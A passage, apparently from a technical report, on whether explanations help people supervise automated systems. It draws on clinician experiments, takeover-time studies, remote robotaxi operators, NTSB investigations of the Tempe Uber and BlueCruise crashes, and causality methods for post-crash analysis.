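The combination of text and saliency map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than without any explanation. When the quality did not match, the combination tended to reduce accuracy, though that result was less certain. Clinicians can't know in advance whether the two will match.

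In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a more systematic kind of mistake. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients in written case descriptions had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased; one, for example, tended to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the patients' X-rays, which highlighted irrelevant areas when the model was biased.

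| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. The clue to the bias was on the screen, but most clinicians missed it or did not let it change their decision. The harm from a biased model was much larger than the benefit of a standard one.

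### What carries over to machines

Both medical experiments used people with relevant training, so overreliance is not limited to students doing an unfamiliar task. Morey and colleagues also found that misleading AI predictions badly affected nurses' judgement. A convincing explanation of a wrong recommendation could plausibly mislead a ship's officer or plant operator too.

The size of the effect measured in clinicians does not apply to operators who have much less time to decide. Clinicians in the study by Kayser and colleagues took about 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with text. A driver who has to take over from an automated car may have only a few seconds, so reading any explanation could do more harm than good.

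A computer's suggested diagnosis leads to no treatment unless a doctor acts on it, whereas an automated car that has not seen a pedestrian keeps driving unless its supervisor intervenes. To reject the car's plan, the supervisor must notice the problem, decide what to do, and brake or steer in time. Correct rejection rates from experiments where people click one of two buttons therefore probably overstate how often a supervisor would prevent an accident.

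Machine operators can often check advice directly against the world, whereas clinicians may have to wait days for a test to show that a diagnosis was wrong. A ship's officer, for example, can look at the radar or out of the window to see whether another ship is where the program shows it. Remote operators lose this advantage when they see only what the machine's own sensors detect.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

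In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offered an account that makes sense of many of these results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right. If an explanation is as hard to check as the task is to do, people have little reason to use it, and many will accept the advice because that takes no effort.

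In five experiments, 731 participants had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI system. In hard mazes, an explanation that showed the AI's route reduced overreliance, because checking whether a marked route crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, which people could solve themselves with little effort, the explanation made no clear difference. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to check and how much money participants could earn for right answers.

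A simplified version of this reasoning is that checking is worth the effort when:

$$q\,d\,L>c$$

Checking advice is worthwhile when *qdL* > *c*, where *q* is the share of advice that is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals a mistake, *L* is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and *c* is the effort of checking. Suppose a mistake takes 60 seconds to correct and a 4-second check catches 80% of mistakes. If 25% of the advice is wrong, checking saves 12 seconds on average, so it is clearly worthwhile. If only 5% is wrong, checking saves an average of 2.4 seconds, less than the 4 seconds it takes.

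This fits the finding that people with the 90% reliable Recommender caught fewer mistakes than people with the less reliable one, even though both groups had the detailed display. It also helps explain the result for written explanations of X-rays. To check whether a sentence about a shadow on the lung supports pneumonia, a clinician has to examine the X-ray almost as carefully as they would without the AI, so *c* is high. If the sentence is accurate but the diagnosis is wrong, checking the sentence won't reveal the mistake, so *d* is low.

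The account supports giving the supervisor of the automated car a display that draws the planned path and outlines detected objects on the camera picture. She would notice a man without an outline standing on the planned path much more easily than a missing entry in a list. A ranking of the features that influenced the plan would be almost useless to her, because she could not tell from it whether the plan was safe.

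The maze is a favourable case, however, because anyone can see that a route that crosses a wall is wrong. Many real tasks have no such test. An operator may not be able to check a forecast of how a chemical reaction will develop, or do the calculation by hand. The participants also had no other work to do and faced no danger.

The loss *L* is also hard for operators to judge. If wrong advice could kill somebody, checking is worth a few seconds even when mistakes are very rare. But an operator who has approved thousands of sound plans has seen checking take time on every one and may never have seen it help. In the 2025 vehicle experiments, students opened the detailed display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which gives some reason to doubt that a warning about the stakes would be enough.

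## Whether an explanation can arrive in time to be acted on

The students who chose between uninhabited vehicles had up to 25 seconds for each decision, but the driver of an automated car that is about to hit somebody may have three seconds. Even an explanation that is easy to check is useless to this driver if producing, reading and acting on it takes longer than the car takes to reach the person.

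### Where the seconds go

After a system makes a dangerous decision, software has to compute the explanation, and the operator has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. The machine also needs time to slow down or turn after the operator acts.

A system can produce an explanation quickly, but a person may need longer to understand it. ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second to compute each saliency map, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres. A car can play a recorded phrase almost at once. Omeiza (2022) argues in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that a heatmap would hardly give a driver a clear enough message for an immediate response.

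Researchers usually measure the human steps together, as takeover time. It starts when the car issues a takeover request, the signal to take control, and ends with the driver's first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on the subject, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers give a lower average, 1.14 seconds.

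A minority of drivers take much longer than average, and so do drivers in difficult traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

Suppose the man with the handcart is 50 metres ahead when the car issues its request. At 50 km/h, the car will reach him in 3.6 seconds. A driver who needs the average 2.72 seconds starts braking 12 metres from the man, but the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so it hits him at about 17 km/h. If the driver spends one more second reading the reason for the request, the car hits the man at 50 km/h. An explanation would help only if it shortened one of the other steps, for example by showing the driver where to look.

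Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds between the request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues report that drivers in one study had little awareness of the situation even with that much time, and that recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds. They calculate that these recommendations leave an average of six seconds after the driver has taken over.

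Drivers need that margin because they may start to steer before they have seen everything that matters. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites studies of where drivers look, which suggest that they need additional time after taking control to perceive all the relevant objects, and proposes telling them where those objects are. This is probably a better use for an explanation than justifying the request to take over, although the paper only sketches the idea.

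A very early request has its own risk, because a driver who can't see anything wrong may take it for a false alarm.

Simulator studies probably also underestimate takeover times on long journeys. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each takeover request came only 30 to 60 seconds after the session started. A driver who had been watching films for two hours might well be slower.

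### Minutes on a ship, longer in a plant

Slower hazards leave time for much more explanation. The table compares the car with two other invented cases. In one, two ships 6 nautical miles apart approach each other head-on, each at 15 knots. In the other, a tank in a chemical plant is slowly filling and will overflow.

| Hazard | Time until harm | When the action must start | Time left before that |
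| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car and pedestrian | 3.6 seconds | 1 second before | 2.6 seconds |
| Two ships | 12 minutes | 4 minutes before | 8 minutes |
| Overflowing tank | 40 minutes | 5 minutes before | 35 minutes |

An explanation as slow to compute as the ventilator attributions would take up to a quarter of the time available to the ship's officer. The plant operator could wait for it, compare it with the gauges and send a colleague to look at the tank.

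But people have these minutes only if they learn of the problem at the start. If the ship's software first detects the other vessel at 2.5 nautical miles, five minutes remain and the officer has one minute before the turn must begin. A plant operator dealing with many alarms at once may also open the relevant explanation too late to act on it.

### Spoken reasons for braking

Experiments with drivers often measure trust and comfort, which are easier to study than crashes. An early exception is *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), in which 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked automatically for obstacles. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

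Students who heard only what the car was doing strayed over the edge of the road most often, 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard why. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" encouraged students to leave the driving to the car. Students who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely on this measure but also had the most negative feelings, perhaps because the message was too much to take in.

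This is modest evidence of a safety benefit. Of the six measures compared, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, only the straying differed significantly. The messages also came too late to help anyone decide whether to brake. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the longest message takes almost three seconds, so the car would have been braking before the message ended.

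Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested the timing of explanations in *Look Who's Talking Now*. Thirty-two people each took four drives in a simulated self-driving car. On one drive, the car gave a reason seven seconds before each unexpected action, and on another, within a second afterwards. On a third it gave no reasons, and on a fourth it asked for permission to act. People rated their trust in the car highest when the reason came before the action. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly.

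Du and colleagues used different events on each drive, so the events may account for some of the difference in trust. The participants also followed an instruction not to take over, so the experiment provides no evidence about safety.

A car can realistically give the driver seven seconds' notice when it is about to leave a congested road. It usually can't when someone steps off the kerb, and if it detected that danger seven seconds ahead, it could brake without the driver's help. The driver therefore often has least to do about the hazards that are easiest to explain in advance.

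Some evidence suggests that early explanations can improve takeovers. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which concerns drone controllers, cites a driving study in which early spoken and visual explanations of a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a collision. Those explanations indicated what to do, so the benefit may have come from the instruction rather than the reason for it.

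### Failures without a warning

A car can issue a takeover request only if it detects a problem. The car that labelled the man with the handcart a stationary object had detected no problem that would trigger a request. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) study such silent failures in *From Awareness to Intent*.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes user studies in which people preferred explanations in risky situations to a continuous stream, which can overload a driver. But showing explanations only in risky situations doesn't work for silent failures, because the car doesn't detect the risk. The display has to be on all the time for the driver to notice that something is missing from it.

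Wang and colleagues tested displays of this kind with 48 drivers in a simulator. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path on the road, a third saw both, and a fourth had no display. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the path ran through the hazard, or both. After practising with one failure, each driver faced six more, in situations such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle.

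| Display | Awareness of the situation, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes | 0.6 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Across all groups, the average rating was 5.2 for awareness and 45.7 for trust, and the highest individual ratings were 7 and 91. Drivers who could see the car's planned path therefore trusted it much more than drivers who saw nothing. It is hard to call this an improvement, because the car had failed in every test event.

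Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures the researchers analysed (about 85%). The displays did not significantly affect whether drivers took over, but darkness and hidden hazards did. Hidden hazards left drivers about one second less to spare than visible ones.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that displays can help indirectly, because drivers with greater awareness took over more successfully. That relationship is difficult to interpret because drivers rated their awareness after each event, and those who had just reacted in time may have given themselves higher ratings. A modest benefit is still plausible, since only 12 drivers used each display and the researchers estimate that the study had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen did improve responses to silent failures.

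We don't know how many collisions the drivers would have avoided, because the simulator skipped the rest of the event after a successful takeover. A takeover counted as successful once the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%. Drivers had an average of 1.1 seconds to spare, a figure that apparently counts missed takeovers as zero. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 15 metres in that time, which is just enough to stop on a dry road but only about half the distance it needs on a wet one.

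### Five steps at 90%

Arriving in time is only one of the five conditions for averting harm, which run from revealing the fault to leading to an effective action. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the explanation works on only 59% of occasions:

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

For comparison, IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The lowest level allows protection that has to act no more than once a year to fail on at most 10% of those occasions. To reach that, each of the five steps would have to work about 98% of the time, because the fifth root of 0.9 is 0.979. The next level allows at most 1% failures, which would require each step to work about 99.8% of the time.

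These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured all five probabilities for a real display, and real steps are not independent. Darkness, for example, can make the camera miss a pedestrian and make it harder for the driver to notice that the pedestrian has no box. The explanation would work 90% of the time if all five steps always failed together, and 50% of the time if no two ever did. Even the 90% case just reaches the limit of the lowest level, and its failures would cluster in scenes such as dark roads, where drivers most need help.

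The 85% takeover rate in the silent-failure experiment also falls short of 90%, even though those drivers had practised and the takeovers did not have to prevent a collision. A low failure rate alone would not meet IEC 61508, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and test a safety function.

An explanation looks much more useful when it supplements an automatic safeguard. Suppose an emergency brake fails 5% of the time and the driver, helped by a display, prevents 59% of the remaining collisions. The overall failure rate falls to about 2%. This assumes that the driver does as well when the brake has failed as at other times, which may not be true if fog or darkness caused the failure.

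### Cars with nobody at the wheel

When a driverless taxi's main functions fail, there is no driver to take over. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a fail-safe function that brings the car to a safe stop instead. Passengers may still want to know why the car stopped, and an explanation can reassure them. Omeiza measured the effect of explanations on how safe 39 people felt during a simulated ride. But feeling safer doesn't make a collision less likely if passengers can't control the car.

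Companies also employ remote staff, who have a narrower role than a driver. Waymo's agents advise its cars but do not steer them, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven US companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies depend on remote staff.

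The Senate report treats communication delays as a serious risk. It lists average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the worst case any company gave was 500. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A picture has to reach the agent and an answer has to return, so the foreign connection adds about half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. That can matter in remote driving, but even with no delay, an agent would need time to notice the problem and decide what to do, which takes drivers in their own cars a few seconds.

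A collision in Santa Monica illustrates the time limit. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. If the agent had needed to stop the car, an average takeover time plus the signal delay in both directions would have totalled about three seconds, and the car would have travelled 23 metres before it started to brake.

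Remote staff can do more once a car has stopped and sent a request for help. The request works as a short explanation because it tells the agent what the car's system is uncertain about. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, the NTSB reports. There was no crash. The question was clear and arrived while the agent could still influence the stopped car, but the agent answered it incorrectly.

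All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case casts doubt on this, as the Senate report points out. A car that asks a question because it can't tell whether the signals are on has little basis for rejecting the answer. It would be safer to require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets the car pass a school bus, and waiting usually takes only a minute or two.

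## Explanations after an accident or a near miss

An investigator may have months to study an accident, so an explanation that would be far too slow for a driver can still be useful. The investigator needs a timestamped record of what the machine sensed, inferred, decided and did, and a way to test which of these events affected the outcome.

A log lists events and their times, such as "labelled as a vehicle, 4.2 seconds before impact". A replay either shows the recorded data on a screen so that people can watch the events, or feeds it to the software to see what the software would do. An explanation states which events led to the crash and why. Someone usually has to infer it from the log, then check it by running replays with one thing changed.

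### The collision in Tempe

The scene with the handcart resembles a real collision. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system. One operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the system's data.

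| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Detected her by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between the two paths above | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | Nothing |
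| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The system detected her early enough to stop, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever its label for her changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay still. So it kept predicting that she would not enter the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards it.

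Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, which it defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt start to braking. The pause gave the system time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but no sound alerted her when it began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had slowed from 44 mph for a planned right turn, although somebody who saw only the speeds might think that it had braked for the woman.

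The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The video from the car could also have misled investigators. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, so it looks as if even an attentive driver could not have stopped. But when police drove the same car slowly along the road at the same time of night, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

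### What would have prevented it?

The log shows the order of events but not which of them mattered. The NTSB reports several tests of what would have happened under different conditions.

| What was different | How it was tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was on | 20 simulations by Volvo, with different walking speeds and angles | No collision in 17, and an impact below 10 mph in the other 3 |
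| The car had Uber's software from September 2018 | Simulation by Uber | Braking began more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and there was no collision |
| The operator was watching the road | Sight lines and braking tests | She would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start reacting in time |

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

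Uber's simulation is less informative about causes because the new software differed from the old version in several ways. It kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer suppressed braking. Investigators would have to reverse these changes one at a time to learn which prevented the collision.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact instead of suppressing the braking, it would still have hit the woman at a little over 30 mph, mainly because the limits Uber had set made the braking build up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. She would have had a better chance of surviving, but the system or the operator would have had to respond earlier to prevent the collision.

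### What an explanation of the model would have revealed

An explanation of the car's perception software would have covered only a small part of what went wrong.

| Cause | Would explaining the model reveal it? | Where investigators found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system never labelled her a pedestrian | Partly, because an explanation might show why | Log |
| It discarded her earlier positions | No, this was a rule in the tracking software | Log and design information |
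| It did not expect people to cross away from crossings | No | Design information |
| It suppressed braking, and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | No | Design information |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking | No | Information from Volvo and Uber |
| The operator was looking at her phone | No | Cabin video and phone records |
| Uber had gone from two operators to one and rarely checked the cabin videos | No | Company records and interviews |

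An explanation could have helped most with the wrong labels in the first row. The NTSB attributes them partly to the absence of a crossing and partly to the general difficulty of identifying objects, but it does not report a test of either cause. Engineers could have replayed the sensor data with the bicycle removed, or with a crossing added to the car's map, and seen whether the label changed. The result would have helped them retrain the software, though they would not have needed it to correct the tracking rule that made every change of label more dangerous.

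The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

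### Two crashes in cars that worked as designed

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at over 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the system braked. Three people died. BlueCruise steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by her phone, and driving 27 mph over the limit.

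Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's speed control does not slow the car for a vehicle that its sensors have never classified as moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without this limit, but Ford would not have expected its detection confidence to be high enough to trigger braking in such conditions.

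A Ford spokesperson responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report published by KVIA. That finding is compatible with the investigators' criticism, which mainly concerns the design. A faithful explanation might have been that the car did not slow down because it was going faster than 65 mph and the vehicle ahead had never moved. Even with that correct explanation, somebody would still have had to ask whether a hands-free system should operate at speeds where it ignores stopped cars. Uber's suppressed braking came from a similar decision to avoid false alarms and rely on a person to handle real emergencies.

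The Fords' recorders also did not store whether an optional function that adjusts the speed to the posted limit was on, or what limit the car had detected. US law does not require cars to record data about partial automation. The NTSB recommended requiring them to record whether each system was available and engaged, its alerts to the driver, and its faults. These records would settle many disputes about who or what was in control. But unless regulators add to the list, investigators may still not learn whether a car detected the vehicle it hit.

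### When removing either fault changes nothing

The tests of the Tempe collision all count something as a cause if the crash would not have happened without it. Lawyers and philosophers call this the but-for test. It works well when each cause was necessary, but fails when there were more causes than were needed to produce the crash.

The emergency brake described earlier fires only if both the camera and the lidar report an obstacle. Suppose mud covers the camera, the lidar has a broken cable, and the car hits somebody.

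| Camera | Lidar | Does the brake fire? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | Faulty | No |
| Repaired | Faulty | No |
| Faulty | Repaired | No |
| Repaired | Repaired | Yes |

If investigators replay the crash with only the camera cleaned or only the lidar repaired, the car still doesn't brake. By the but-for test, neither fault caused the crash, which is absurd.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov et al., 2026) applies Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality to such cases. The theory concerns the causes of one particular event, not what tends to cause such events in general. It lets investigators change other facts before applying the but-for test. With the lidar repaired, the camera fault determines whether the brake fires, so it counts as a cause. The lidar fault also counts, by the same test with the camera repaired.

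The theory also gives each cause *v* a degree of responsibility:

$$\text{responsibility}(v)=\frac{1}{|V'|}$$

*V*′ is the smallest set of causes that includes *v* and whose removal would change the outcome, with none superfluous. Here it contains both faults, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the brake fired when either sensor reported an obstacle, repairing one sensor would be enough to change the outcome, and each fault would have a responsibility of 1. Responsibility scores therefore distinguish two designs with identical Shapley values.

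Another difficult case is a backup cause that never took effect. In an example by the philosopher David Lewis, two children throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, but the second would have done so a moment later. Again, neither throw passes the but-for test. Actual causality identifies the first throw as the cause, because it lets investigators hold fixed the fact that the second stone hit nothing. But they have to know which stone arrived first, so a crash record needs accurate times.

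In Tempe, either Volvo's emergency braking or an attentive operator would probably have prevented the collision. The lack of emergency braking and the operator's inattention therefore both pass the simple but-for test, and each has a responsibility of 1. Since the formula scores them equally, calling the operator's inattention the probable cause and Uber's decisions contributing causes depends on a judgement about what the operator and Uber should each have done.

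### Finding the obstacles behind a crash

Elimelech and colleagues developed two algorithms for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. They tested the algorithms on a simulated car that uses lidar and a neural network to steer around obstacles on a track. After a crash, the algorithms look for the smallest group of obstacles that would lead to the same crash without the others.

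Two rules prevent misleading answers. First, the explanation may include only obstacles that the car had observed, because an unseen obstacle farther along the track cannot have affected its steering. Second, the car must hit the same obstacle as in the original accident. If it avoids that obstacle and crashes into another, the remaining obstacles explain a different accident.

The first algorithm tries every combination of the observed obstacles. It always finds the smallest explanation, but the number of simulations doubles with each additional obstacle. The second is designed to need fewer:

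1. It removes random groups of obstacles, typically in 200 trial runs, and notes which removals prevent the original crash.
2. It estimates each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest of these groups.
3. It starts with an empty track and adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
4. It tries every combination of the obstacles it has added, in case fewer are enough.

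The researchers used 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Simulations, first algorithm | Simulations, second algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

Both algorithms found explanations of the same size, but the second saved work only in the more complicated scenes. It also needs enough trial runs to estimate responsibility well. With 100 runs instead of 200, poor estimates left more combinations to check in the last step, so it took 1,261 simulations for 15 obstacles. Skipping that step made it much faster, but its explanations were two to three times as large.

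An explanation of this kind can help engineers generate similar crashes and test whether a new version of the software avoids them, but it doesn't show why the network steered into the obstacle. The method also needs a simulator that reproduces the crash, and it assumes that only the obstacles vary between runs. After a real collision, investigators might not know exactly how slippery the road was or how fast a pedestrian was walking, which is why Volvo ran 20 variations.

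A sufficient explanation can also be a poor guide to repairs. For the two faulty sensors, the first algorithm would report only one fault, and an engineer who repaired it would still have a car that couldn't brake. Elimelech and colleagues suggest that the smallest group of faults whose removal prevents the failure may be more suitable, but they leave this to future work.

### What a recorder has to keep

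A causal test can be no more reliable than the record it starts from. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, quote a recommendation by the UK's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to question an automated system after an incident, and that the system should store key data from before, during and after an accident. They add that a recorder has to be connected to a way to communicate causes in a form people can understand.

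UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without constant supervision. These cars must record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre. They must also record when the driver overrides the system and when the car detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to within a second. A 2022 EU regulation extends such records to fully automated vehicles and includes messages to and from remote operators. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems.

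The events listed in Regulation 157 mainly show whether the person or the system was driving. If Uber's car had recorded only these events, investigators would have learned that the system was on, that the operator took the wheel just before impact, and that there was a collision. They would not have learned about the changing labels and discarded positions.

For the "Molly problem" survey, a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, asked people to imagine that a driverless car hits a girl called Molly when there are no witnesses. Large majorities expected the car to be able to recall when it detected her, whether it recognised her as a person, when it identified the risk, and what it did about it. Most wanted similar records of near misses. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they may have cared more about the subject than most people do. But an investigator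 should ask the same four questions, and Uber's data contain the answers. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, never recognised her as a person, identified the risk at 1.2 seconds, and planned a gentle slowdown at 0.2 seconds.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box" that would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states, much as a flight recorder does in an aircraft. Winfield and others published a draft open standard for such a device in social robots in 2022.

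The internal states matter because a mistake in one part of a system can make a later part do something harmful. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. The perception software had misclassified the situation, so the planning software pulled over instead of keeping the car where it was. A record of the car's movements alone would make the planner look responsible. An end-to-end driving network may have no labels or predicted paths to record, in which case investigators would need the images and the exact version of the network to run it again.

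The trigger for saving a recorder's data also matters. Hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car, and the airbags did not deploy in the Tempe collision. A recorder that saves data only after a severe impact could lose the data from such a collision, and would certainly lose the data from a near miss.

### Findings that nobody acts on

An explanation found after a crash can prevent later accidents, but only if somebody changes the machine, the rules or the way people work. After the Tempe crash, Uber corrected the software, left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that alert supervisors when the driver looks away, and set up a separate safety department. It resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

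Uber already had the information it needed to make many of these changes before anyone died. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing the road away from crosswalks. The company trained operators for this with motorised dummies but did not program the software to expect such pedestrians. On her previous lap, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The cabin camera recorded this, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her videos.

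The NTSB can only recommend changes, and it has repeated some recommendations for years. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting when drivers stop paying attention. In the Fords that crashed in 2024, a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, so a driver could repeatedly look away without an alert. The NTSB (2026) sent its new findings to the US transportation secretary on 14 April, and Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration".

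## How to test an explanation for people whose decisions affect safety

Developers can test, before any crash, whether the person in charge understands what the machine is doing. They can give the explanation display to the people who will use it, make the machine fail in a simulator, and count how many of its mistakes those people stop. But Kayser and colleagues note that researchers seldom test explanations with their intended users. The usual tests are quicker and cheaper, but a good result on them is a poor predictor of what people will do.

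### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted ways of testing explanations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is. The table applies these levels to the remote supervisor who approves an automated car's plan for driving around a stopped van.

| Level | Example | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
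| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computed scores, no people | Erase each object that the explanation names from the camera picture, and measure how far the planned path moves | The explanation matches the software's behaviour in those scenes | Whether anybody can use it |
| Simplified tasks with lay people | Show volunteers the explanation and ask them to predict whether the car will stop | People can learn something about the software from it | Whether a supervisor would notice a dangerous plan |
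| Real tasks with real users | Have trained supervisors approve or reject plans in a simulator, some of them dangerous | How often supervisors stop a dangerous plan | What happens in situations outside the test, or after months in the job |

The cheaper levels of testing are useful for ruling out explanation methods. A developer can compute faithfulness scores for thousands of scenes overnight and drop a method that fails before paying people to try it. A method that passes still needs testing at the other levels, because people may not understand a faithful explanation, or may understand it and still approve an unsafe plan.

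Simplified tasks also change what people pay attention to. A volunteer who has to predict the car's next move will study the explanation, because the task is about the software. A supervisor has to think about the road, and nobody reminds her to look at the explanation before she presses "approve".

### Why satisfaction and trust are poor substitutes

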